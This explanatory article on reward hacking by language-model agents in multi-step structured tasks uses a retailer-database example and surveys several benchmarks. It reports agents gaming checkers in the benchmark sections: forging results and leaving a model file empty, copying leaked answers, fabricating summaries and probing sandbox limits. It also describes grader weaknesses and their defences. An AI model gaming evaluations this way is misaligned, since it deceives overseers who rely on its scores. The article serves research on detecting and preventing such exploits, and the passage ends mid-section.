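# Reward Hacking in Multi-Step Structured Tasks: How Task Structure Affects Exploitation

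## Background: agents, rewards and tasks made of steps

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured, without doing the task the designer intended. It occurs mainly in reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system acts, receives a score and gradually comes to favour actions that scored well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The designers wanted the boat to race, but the score rewarded collecting power-ups. The score that a program computes is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective.

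Language models now often work as agents that call tools, read the results and choose what to do next. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this with older preference-based training, where each episode is one prompt and one response. An agent acts over many steps in a changing environment and can receive a reward at any step. Some of these environments are structured, with a fixed set of actions, a state that an outsider can inspect, and steps that depend on earlier ones. A database that the agent queries is one example.

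### A database of twelve tables

Suppose a retailer keeps a database of 12 tables, and someone asks which city's customers returned the most items in March. Answering requires only the returns, orders and customers tables. The other nine cover irrelevant subjects such as suppliers, payments and staff. The agent starts with the question and the table names but does not know the schema, meaning the columns and the links between tables. It can list a table's columns, run a read-only query, or submit a final query as its answer, which ends the attempt.

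Each of these moves is an action, and what the database returns (a list of columns, some rows, an error message) is an observation. The state is the full condition of the environment, which the agent sees only in part. For example, *TRUST-SQL* (2026), which trains agents to query unfamiliar databases, treats the complete schema as a hidden state. *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) instead uses "state" to mean what the agent has in view, which includes the request, the history so far and its remaining interaction budget.

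The policy is the rule that picks the next action. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as π(· | h), a probability distribution over actions given the history h. At turn t, the agent draws an action a from this distribution, and the environment returns a new observation, which joins the history. The whole sequence from question to submission is a trajectory. For example, a competent agent might list the columns of the returns table, find an order number there, follow it to the orders table and from there to the customers, test a query that joins all three, and submit it.

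Real systems look much like this. *BIRD-RL* (2026) gives its agent one tool for exploratory queries and another for the final submission, and forces a submission on the last turn. *ReToolSQL* (2026) allows read-only tools and at most eight turns.

The agent gets its reward at the end, when a program runs the submitted query and a gold query, which is a reference query whose result counts as correct. The reward is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise.

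### What counts as reward hacking, and what does not

Suppose the gold query returns a single word, Leeds. An agent sees that Leeds has the most customers, guesses that it also has the most returned items, and submits a query that just prints "Leeds". It gets the full reward without counting any returned items. The agent exploits a flaw in the reward, which compares only the queries' results.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a two-part test that fits this case: the model's developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly on the evaluation function. Skalse and colleagues define hackability more abstractly, as a property of two reward functions and not of an agent's actions. If J₁(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) is the average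 total under the proxy, the pair is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that the proxy ranks the truly worse policy higher.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, where the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, switching from one set of rooms to another can never raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen. Such proxies are rare. When every randomised policy is allowed, they exist only if either the true reward function or the proxy is constant.

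A mistake can produce the same score as an exploit. Suppose another agent counts items by order date instead of return date, and Leeds still has the highest count. That agent also scores 1 despite its wrong query, but it was trying to answer the question.

Kezendirane (2026) compared such cases in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. An agent had to reconcile six orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of the orders in its scope that it had marked complete. In one scripted run, the agent worked through all six orders, made errors in three and marked all six complete. In another, it reconciled three and removed the other three from the scope. Both runs had a visible score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5. To tell them apart, Kezendirane reversed the suspect action in the final state and recomputed the score. Restoring the removed orders to the scope lowered the second run's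 score to 0.5. The first run was honest and had nothing to reverse, so its score stayed at 1.0.

The distinction matters because honest failures are common. In 60 unscripted runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, Kezendirane counted 29 honest failures whose score exceeded their true progress, against 14 runs with an attempted exploit. On its own, a gap between score and progress is therefore weak evidence of hacking.

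In a capability failure, the agent cannot do the work. Its query fails or its turns run out, and it correctly gets 0. Such failures complicate comparisons between models because some exploits take skill. A model may have a low exploit rate (the share of runs in which an agent takes a shortcut the designer did not intend) because it is unable to exploit the task, not because it avoids doing so. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that models without reasoning training sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings for hacking to be possible.

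The designer would accept some shortcuts. If the orders table also recorded returned items and their dates, the agent could skip the returns table and answer from two tables instead of the expected three, and the designer would probably be pleased. Google DeepMind (2020) makes the same distinction between Move 37, a pivotal move by its Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts, and an agent that flipped a block to satisfy its reward. Both were unexpected, but only flipping the block defeated the purpose of the task.

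So the border depends on what the designer wanted, which designers seldom write down in full. Evaluators differ on whether the agent's own intent should matter too. NIST, the US standards agency, leaves intent out, because a score stops measuring what the evaluator meant it to measure whether or not the model understood that it was cheating. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call a pass "unearned" if it does not reflect the intended capability. They call it a "violation" only if the record also shows a concrete mechanism, a knowing choice to pursue it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. The lucky query about order dates would be unearned but not a violation.

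Both positions seem right for their own purpose, because a model's intent matters for predicting how it will behave elsewhere but not for deciding whether a benchmark score is valid. Agents do exploit tasks knowingly. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, agents frequently submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. But trajectories are hard to judge consistently. When two of the Scale AI researchers behind the violation rule independently labelled 39 trajectories as legitimate or unearned, they agreed on 34, and the same person was the harsher judge in the other five.

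### How a score becomes a training update

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, like the 1 or 0 for the submitted query. A step reward scores intermediate actions or states, for instance by adding a small amount for each query that runs without an error.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training a model on such rewards. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the others. Suppose four attempts at the question about returns receive invented scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first joins the right three tables, the second only prints "Leeds", the third miscounts, and the fourth runs out of turns. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempts advantages of +1,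 +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes every token (roughly, a word fragment) that the model wrote in the first two attempts more likely, and every token in the last two less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each change, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

Training reinforces the honest query and the printed "Leeds" equally. It would also reinforce the lucky mistake about order dates just as much, because the calculation doesn't depend on why an attempt scored well. Within a successful attempt, wasted steps are reinforced as much as decisive ones.

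Now suppose the question is hard and only the printed "Leeds" scores 1. The average falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the exploit's advantage rises from 1 to about 1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A rare exploit is therefore reinforced especially strongly on a task where honest attempts fail. If all four attempts score the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, so an exploit that it never tries cannot be reinforced.

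Outcome rewards are attractive because the designer has to define only the correct result, but they ignore how the model reached it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a checker that examines only the answer can give a valid derivation and a fabricated one the same score. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on multi-turn coding tasks, rewarding only the complete trajectory, and tracked the quality of individual steps separately. The trajectory reward rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097. A rising outcome reward is therefore poor evidence that the steps are improving. This result does not prove hacking, however, and the trained model had become better at recovering from errors.

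With step rewards, GRPO normalises the reward for each step across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so early actions share in the credit for what follows. This can help when the step scores are accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that exact step values, which they could calculate for a small grid game, made the trained agent much steadier when it had few turns. For most real tasks nobody can calculate such values, so the designer has to use a proxy for each step, which an agent can exploit just as it can exploit a proxy for the result.

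### Exploits in training and exploits under test

The term "reward hacking" covers two situations. During training, an exploit that earns reward changes the model, making it more likely to repeat the exploit. When researchers test a finished model, the score does not change the model, so an exploit reveals a tendency the model already had. NIST uses the term only for training and calls exploits in evaluations "cheating", while other writers use one term for both. The definition above covers both situations, with the evaluator's score in place of reward.

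One of the test settings built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues illustrates the second situation. A model had to work through a set of task files, one of which was empty, and its prompt showed that the checker looked only for an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, invented a summary of an article that did not exist. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also examines finished models. It gave 13 models from 2025 and earlier a series of multi-step tool tasks and scored correctness separately from exploitation, so one run could be both correct and exploitative.

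Studies also differ in whether they count exploits that fail. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports three counts for 1,300 runs on very long software tasks: runs with any exploit-like action, runs that submitted work containing a bypass of the checker, and runs in which the bypass earned reward. The last count was zero. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for unusually high scores by OpenAI's o3 on one set of research tasks and read those runs by hand. This method mostly finds exploits that earned reward. *BenchShield* (2026) reports that, for almost all attempts, ordinary logs don't show whether the attempt reached the reward.

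| Study | Runs examined | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 1,300 runs, passing or not | Attempted / submitted / rewarded exploit | 13.8% / 10.2% / 0% |
| Thaman | All runs of 13 models | Any logged exploit, paid or not | 0% to 13.9%, by model |
| Kezendirane | 60 runs of one small model | Attempted / score-raising exploit | 14 runs / 12 runs |
| *BenchShield* | 456 trajectories | Any exploit episode | 314 trajectories (69%), 419 episodes |
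| Luo and colleagues | Passing runs only | Tasks with a violation, on SWE-Bench Pro | 73% (Claude Fable 5), 11% (Fable 5.1), 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

These figures are not directly comparable. The rule in the last row counts only passing runs, so it would exclude all 132 bypasses that agents submitted in SWE-Marathon, because the checker caught them. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead, which removes the task from the calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling different mechanisms into a single rate. It recommends that each study report its unit of analysis, the agent's opportunity to inspect the tests, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

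### Six features of task structure

Two tasks can pay for the same result and still differ greatly in how easily an agent can exploit them. Six features account for much of the difference, and the retailer's database has all of them:

- What the agent can reach. With read-only queries it can look at tables but cannot change them. An agent with a command line on the same machine might find the gold query itself.
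- Difficulty, meaning how much honest work the task demands. A question that needs three clearly named tables is easier than one that needs nine with cryptic column names.
- Length, or the number of actions between the question and the submission.
- Dependence between steps. The agent cannot join returns to orders until it knows which column links them. A designer can also enforce dependence, as Thaman does by recomputing the earlier results and rejecting forged ones.
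- Whether the agent can check its own work. It can see that a trial query runs and gives plausible numbers, but it cannot see the gold result.
- How the designer divides the reward. All of it may come at the end, or some may go to intermediate steps, including a coverage reward for the share of the needed tables that the agent has reached.

Experiments seldom vary these one at a time. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, for example, a chain of five steps is longer than a chain of four, and its fifth step is also the first that the grader checks against data or limits hidden from the agent. If agents exploit more at that point, the extra length, their inability to check their own work, or both could explain it.

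## What the agent can reach, and which exploits that allows

An agent can exploit a task only through the actions its interface offers. In the retailer's database, it can only read tables and submit a query. Almost the only exploit available is therefore to submit a query that scores well without computing the answer, like the one that just prints "Leeds".

If the designer gives the same agent a shell, a command line through which it can read and write files and run programs, more exploits become possible even though the question and database stay the same. Besides finding the gold query, the agent might alter the script that compares the results or fake the output file of an earlier step.

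In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, a coding agent instructed to find ways to score without doing the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws and scored almost perfectly on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The paper sorts the flaws into eight classes. Five concern what the agent can read or influence: the agent shares an environment with the grader, it can reach the reference answers, it has more permissions than it needs, the grader runs its code, or the grader trusts its output. The other three concern scoring: an AI judge open to manipulation, loose text matching, and checks with gaps in their logic. Restricting the agent to a read-only query tool can remove most of the first five but doesn't address the other three. Because BenchJack was looking for exploits on purpose, the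 audit provides little evidence of how often an ordinary agent would use one.

*BenchShield* supports the same division. Its analysis of six standard isolation measures found that moving the grader into a separate environment removes most of the ways an agent can reach answers or interfere with grading. None of the six helps if the success criterion is weak, or if the grader awards a pass when something breaks. A separate grader also doesn't help when the answers are available elsewhere. In one task that required matching telecom records, an agent downloaded the hidden labels from a public repository and derived its submission from them. The isolated grader worked as designed and gave full reward. Another agent earned the same reward by building a matching program from the files it was supposed to use, so access to the labels made copying possible but not inevitable.

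### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman presented the Reward Hacking Benchmark at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It tests what agents do when they have a shell. Each agent works in a sandbox with a shell, a Python interpreter, file access and no network, and has 15 minutes per task. The main tasks form four families:

- cleaning raw data and training a model on it
- tracing a fault through service logs
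- making a program run faster
- rebuilding a dataset from scattered files

Each family has six steps. An agent may get a step on its own or as part of a chain, where it needs the files it produced earlier. The prompt asks the agent to complete the task and mentions neither cheating nor monitoring.

Thaman modelled the layout on common practice, placing grading scripts and task metadata near the input files, and reports adding no deliberate weaknesses. But the standard setup contains decoy files, so the measured exploit rates depend partly on how strongly the layout encourages cheating.

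The sandbox logs every command, every file the agent reads or writes, and every change to a protected file. Fixed rules convert the log into labels. For example, editing a grading script counts as tampering, and reading the grader's metadata counts as leakage. A run can receive several labels, and a fixed order determines which is the main one. A separate grader outside the sandbox recomputes the expected output to check whether the work is correct.

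Thaman checked the rules by hand on 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three flagged runs were false alarms, all borderline cases in which the agent listed a folder but didn't use its contents. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. The check supports the individual flags better than the total number of exploits. Finding none in 50 is compatible with up to about 6% of all unflagged runs containing an exploit, and since most runs are unflagged, that could double the total. Thaman describes the published rates as lower bounds.

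The 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, each attempted ten instances of every family and 35 chains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of 0%, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 1.3%. Four other models stayed below 1%, and their main exploit was reading something that revealed the answer. OpenAI's o3 reached 11.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate at 13.9%. Both mostly exploited tasks by altering or forging files.

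Exploit rates varied even when the tools were the same. o3's rate ranged from 7.5% on the data-pipeline tasks to 14.5% on the tasks about program speed. Rates also rose with difficulty and chain length, fell when Thaman hardened the environment, and differed widely between two closely related models.

### Which exploits survive in a read-only database

Thaman sorts exploits into six categories. Some of them need a shell, and others need only an answer that somebody scores.

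| Category | With a shell | In the retailer's read-only database |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reading the answer from a file near the task | Survives only if a table that the agent can query contains the answer |
| Tampering | Changing the grading script or the measurement | Gone, provided that permissions block every write |
| Sequence manipulation | Forging an intermediate file to skip earlier work | Mostly gone, because the agent hands in only a final query |
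| Proxy gaming | Satisfying a format check or a metric with empty work | Survives |
| Special-casing | Hard-coding answers to the visible checks | Survives, as when the agent prints "Leeds" |
| Denial of evaluation | Making the grader crash or run out of time | Pays only if the grader discards failed runs instead of scoring them 0 |

The entry for tampering depends on the read-only restriction covering the grader as well as the agent. The grader has to run the submitted query, so code written by the agent reaches the grader. If the grader's database connection can write, the environment is not read-only while the query runs.

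An agent can game a proxy through the query alone. In *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025), a model earned partial credit for partly correct results. It learned to return every city where an athlete had won medals, even though the question asked only for the city with the most medals.

Thaman classified 31% of the exploits as sequence manipulation, 24% as leakage and 19% as tampering. Together, these categories make up about three-quarters of the exploits by agents with a shell, and a read-only database mostly prevents them. The exploit rate might fall by less than that, because an agent that cannot forge a file may guess the answer instead. The benchmark never gives the same agents the same question through both interfaces, so we don't know how often they would switch to guessing.

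### Forging an intermediate result

Sequence manipulation is possible only in multi-step tasks. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. The visible checker looked for a model file and a report with three performance figures. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker and found that the checker never opened the model file. It made up plausible figures, left the model file empty and passed every visible check. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

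The defence is to recompute the earlier results. In the log tasks, the first step finds the period when a fault occurred, the second lists the requests in that period that match certain conditions, and the third retrieves the full record of each one. For each step, the grader computes the correct result from the original data and compares its hash, a short fingerprint of the content, with the hash of the agent's file. It therefore rejects any file that differs from the correct result, including an invented list of requests in the right format.

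This blocks forgery but not copying. At the second step of the log tasks, o3 found a metadata file that already contained the correct list and copied it. That took two tool calls, while doing the step honestly takes about eight. Because the copied list was correct, recomputation could not expose the copying, and only the log of file reads revealed it.

Recomputation also requires each step to have a result that the designer can calculate in advance, which is easy for a list of matching requests but hard for a research plan or a piece of writing. Recomputation keeps forgery from being rewarded but doesn't stop agents from attempting it, which is how sequence manipulation could be the most common exploit in a benchmark that rejects forged files.

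### Leaked answers in training environments

A leaked answer does more damage in training than in a test, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on several kinds of agent task at once. In one kind, called CodeWorld, the agent had to build a feature of an existing program. Some environments still contained the finished code in leftover build files, package caches or spare copies of the source, and agents found and copied it. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward.

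The second figure is much higher because honest success was rare. Given the two percentages, at most 29% of the trajectories earned any reward, even if every copied answer did. When Zhang and colleagues screened the CodeWorld tasks with eight attempts each, all eight failed on about 83% of them. Their training method, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same task, so it reinforced a copied answer most strongly where every other attempt failed.

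Zhang and colleagues removed the copies they had identified, along with version histories that exposed fixes, and protected the test files. These changes restricted what the agent could reach. Their office tasks had a separate scoring fault. An AI judge gave full reward to a trajectory in which the system had rejected 90 malformed tool calls over 144 turns, and training later collapsed as such calls spread. Penalties and shorter limits delayed the problem only briefly. Training stayed stable once they ended each attempt at its first malformed call and gave it zero reward.

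Agents also look for leaks that are not there. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested eight coding models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, on 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM software projects. Each model attempted each task three times. Gui blocked the network, made the environment read-only and purged all later versions from the project history, so there was no answer to find. The study therefore counts attempts, at three levels of severity:

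- Low: the agent looks through the version history for later changes.
- High: it searches the internal storage of that history for material that no longer appears in it.
- Critical: it searches the rest of the machine or probes the limits of the sandbox.

At least one model made such an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, had one hit, for inspecting installed packages in a task about a build failure, where doing so is ordinary engineering.

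The figure of 18 out of 20 pools 24 runs for each task, and Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke the behaviour, so it is not an exploit rate. The critical level also includes listing system folders, which a programmer might do for innocent reasons. The recorded reasoning is stronger evidence. One model inferred that it was probably in a benchmark, guessed that the fix might still be in the stored history, and went looking for it.

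Gui argues that models learned this search in training environments that leaked answers, and the CodeWorld figures make that plausible. The study shows that the search persists when nothing has leaked, but it doesn't establish where the search came from, because Gui did not train some models with leaks and others without.

Gui's environment was read-only, like the retailer's database, but its agents could still search a whole file system. Read-only access stops agents from tampering with the grader. The database agent can't reach leaked answers because its tool reads only the tables.

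Even with that tool, the model can still draw on one other source, its own memory. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), an audit of three open-weight models on programming benchmarks, lists training memory as a shortcut alongside version history and the original project's code. Gui counts recall as legitimate because the model already has the knowledge when the run begins. For a benchmark meant to measure problem-solving, it seems better to count recall as a shortcut, because a model that remembers the gold query for a public database question has not shown that it can explore the database. Telling models to write original solutions greatly reduced the shortcuts in the audit, but the paper concludes that such instructions cannot replace isolation.

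### Unhackable proxies and the set of possible policies

Removing actions from an agent removes policies it could follow, and Skalse and colleagues show that the set of possible policies determines whether a safe proxy can exist. They call a proxy unhackable if, like the one that rewarded cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true order of two policies in the set, though ties are allowed. Two cases are uninteresting: a trivial reward function, which gives every policy the same value, and an equivalent proxy, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A useful proxy would distinguish between some policies without reproducing the full true ranking.

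An invented example shows how the set of policies matters. Suppose the agent can only submit the right city (A), a shortlist of three cities that includes the right one (B), or a wrong city (C). The proxy is the execution reward, which the agent receives only when its result matches the gold result.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: right city | 1 | 1 |
| B: shortlist | 0.5 | 0 |
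| C: wrong city | 0 | 0 |
| M: A 40% of the time, C 60% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D: copies a leaked gold query | 0 | 1 |

With only A, B and C, the proxy is unhackable because A comes first under both rewards and the proxy ties B with C rather than reversing their order. The proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, so it is one of the useful cases.

If the agent can also choose at random between submissions, M becomes possible. B scores higher than M on the true reward (0.5 to 0.4), but M scores higher than B on the proxy (0.4 to 0). The same proxy is now hackable, even though the agent has no new actions.

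A policy's value is J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and a reward function is a direction in the same space, with policies further along it scoring higher. If two non-trivial reward functions rank the policies differently, they point in different directions, so some small change in the frequencies raises the value under one and lowers it under the other.

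A set of policies contains an open set if it leaves room to move in every direction around some policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any such set, an unhackable proxy must be equivalent to the true reward unless one of the two is trivial. The result applies to the set of all randomised policies, the set of all nearly optimal policies, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

With a finite number of policies, there may be no pair separated by such a step. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful proxy then exists by gradually turning the direction of the true reward towards its opposite. Some pair of policies must become tied before any pair reverses order, so stopping at the first tie gives an unhackable proxy, like the execution reward that ties B with C.

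*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. A, B and C meet this condition because their frequencies are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A, C and M do not, because M lies on the line between A and C. Any reward function must then rank these three in their order along the line, rank them in reverse or tie them all, so no useful proxy exists.

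### How far a narrow interface restricts the policies

An agent with a read-only query tool still samples its output at random, and training can shift probability from one submission to another. Its set of possible policies is therefore not finite, so M remains possible and the execution reward remains hackable.

The general theorem may not cover a language model. The model has far fewer parameters than there are possible histories, so the policies it can represent do not fill an open region of the space of all policies. For infinite sets without such a region, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't, but they leave the general case unsettled. The reversal between B and M doesn't depend on the theorem, though, and requires only a model that can vary how often it makes each submission.

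The narrow tool does remove D, which matters more than the formal definition suggests. Without D, training that keeps raising the proxy must give more and more probability to A, which is also the best policy under the true reward. Reversals near that point are small. For example, a policy that submits A 92% of the time and C otherwise scores 0.92 on both measures, while one that submits A 90% of the time and B otherwise has a true reward of 0.95 and a proxy reward of 0.90. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although its true reward is 0.03 lower. With D available, a policy with a true reward of 0 has the highest possible proxy reward, and training can settle there. This is more likely when copying is easier than solving the task, as it was in CodeWorld.

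Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. They conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting either the possible policies or the optimisation. An interface can rule out some policies by omitting actions that only exploits need. It cannot rule out the query that prints "Leeds", because the agent submits that query through the same action as a legitimate one, so distinguishing the two requires a different scoring rule.

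## How difficulty and length change the rate of exploitation

An interface limits which exploits an agent can use. Whether the agent uses one also depends on how the exploit compares with doing the task honestly, and that comparison changes as tasks get longer.

Suppose a task needs n honest steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.97, and one failed step ruins the attempt. The honest route then succeeds with probability 0.97ⁿ, which is 69% for 12 steps and 50% for 23. A shortcut that passes the checker 60% of the time is therefore more likely to succeed than the honest route on tasks of 17 or more steps.

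The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that all are equally hard, and that the agent can't go back and repair a mistake. Real agents often repair mistakes, which moves the break-even point to longer tasks. The calculation also assumes that the shortcut works equally well at any length, that a failed shortcut is no worse for the agent than a failed honest attempt, and that only the chance of passing affects the agent's choice. Something else clearly affects most models' choices, since they don't take the shortcut in every task beyond the break-even point. The calculation can therefore predict whether exploitation should rise or fall, but not how often it will happen.

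It also ignores effort, and the shortcut often takes less. When o3 copied the finished list in Thaman's log task, it needed about a quarter of the tool calls that honest work takes. A model in training also doesn't have to compare the two routes. If it sometimes tries each, a method such as GRPO strengthens whichever scores higher on average.

### Harder versions of the same tasks

The step counts in the illustration come from Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, where every step has a standard and a hard variant. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. The hard variants have two to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter time and memory budgets, adversarial inputs, stricter output formats and more hidden checks.

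| Model (2025 or earlier) | Exploit rate, hard | Exploit rate, standard | Hard rate as a multiple of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 22.3% | 13.9% | 1.6 |
| o3 | 19.6% | 11.8% | 1.7 |
| o4-mini | 15.2% | 8.4% | 1.8 |
| o3-mini | 13.8% | 7.1% | 1.9 |
| o1 | 12.4% | 6.8% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7% | 4.6% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 0.9% | 4.6 |
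| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 0.6% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 0.8% | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 3.4% | 0.6% | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8% | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0% | – |

The exploitation rate rose for all 13 models, and the average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Models that already exploited frequently had the largest increases in percentage points, but the proportional increase was larger among models that seldom did. DeepSeek-V3's rate grew more than sixfold, while o3's grew by two-thirds. Thaman cautions that a rise from 0% to 1.8% in a single model is not statistically significant. However, chance would be very unlikely to produce a rise in all 13.

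Thaman concludes that even carefully trained models start to exploit once honest work passes a threshold of complexity. The increase in exploitation seems well supported, but testing two levels of difficulty cannot show a threshold, because a steady rise would look the same.

The cause of the increase is also less certain than the increase itself. Thaman argues that the hard variants require more honest work while leaving the available exploits unchanged. But the hard variants contain more decoys, which are part of what tempts an agent in this benchmark. They also have more hidden checks, so the agent can confirm less of its own work. A tighter time limit may lead an agent to fabricate a result even when the number of steps stays the same. The hard variants therefore change what the agent can reach and check, as well as the difficulty.

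The median of 23 calls is itself biased because it covers only honest runs that succeeded and excludes those in which the agent gave up or faked the result. The extra work that the hard variants require may therefore be greater than the difference between the two medians.

### The jump at five steps

Thaman also varied length directly by joining steps into chains. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four. They jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. The rise was steeper for models trained to reason mainly by reinforcement learning.

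Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first one the agent can't check. In the first four steps, the agent can compare its output with something it has, such as a row count or a required format. The fifth step evaluates the trained model on hidden data in the data-pipeline family, and in the log family it runs the agent's repair script on records the agent has never seen.

Being able to check a step might matter because the agent can then retry it if it fails. If each honest try succeeds 90% of the time, an agent that can check its work will succeed within three tries 99.9% of the time, while an agent that can't tell whether it succeeded stays at 90%. Honest work is therefore more likely to succeed on checkable steps.

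But in these chains, the first uncheckable step always arrives together with a fifth step, so the jump could come from length alone. Two details of the benchmark count against the checking explanation:

- In the program-speed family, the grader already uses hidden tests at the third and fourth steps. If hidden checks caused the jump, it should come earlier there, but Thaman reports it at five steps in all four families.
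- Thaman also built chains from small deterministic tasks, such as validating dates or counting functions, which have no held-out data. Their exploit rate showed the same broad trend with length, though it averaged only 2.3% at five steps.

Part of the rise occurs because longer chains have more steps to exploit, and a chain counts as exploitative if the agent exploits any of them. If an agent exploited each step with a constant probability of 1.7%, regardless of chain length, its chain rate would be about 3% at two steps, 8% at five and 11% at seven. That would explain a smooth rise, but not a jump followed by a plateau.

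The jump may also be partly noise. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so one exploit changes its rate by 20 percentage points. The 13 models together attempted 65 chains of each length, so the 8.1% rate at five steps represents about five exploited chains. The true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 17%. If the jump appears in all four families, it would be based on only one or two exploits in each.

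An experiment could separate the two explanations by building chains of every length in three forms: one with a hidden check at the second step, one with a hidden check only at the last step, and one in which the agent can check everything. In the data-pipeline family, the agent could check its fifth step if it received a labelled sample resembling the hidden data. Counting exploits per step would remove the effect of exposure. The jump in exploitation should move with the hidden check if checking matters, and stay at five steps if length matters.

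Such an experiment would need many more runs. Distinguishing a rate of 4% from one of 8% with the usual 80% power takes about 550 chains in each condition, and Thaman says a run on a leading model costs $5 to $50. The retailer's database would be a cheaper setting. Every agent could answer the same question about returns, and half could also receive the official total of items returned in March. An agent could use the total to check its count, but the total wouldn't reveal the city.

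### Visible and held-out tests in large projects

Software projects vary in length much more than five-step chains. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. A held-out set combines the same features. If the project is a SQL database engine, the visible tests try joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and a held-out test uses all three in a single query. The specification already requires such combinations, so a sound program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap

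Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test the share of held-out tests.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in projects of every size, but the gap grew with project size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. However, the R² was only 0.21, so most of the variation comes from factors other than size.

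Larger projects in *SpecBench* also have fewer visible tests per line of code. The short projects average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines. The long ones average 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. Zhao and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the connections between features multiply much faster than the tests of single features. The gap might be smaller in a long project if the number of visible tests grew in proportion to the code.

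### How much of the gap is honest failure

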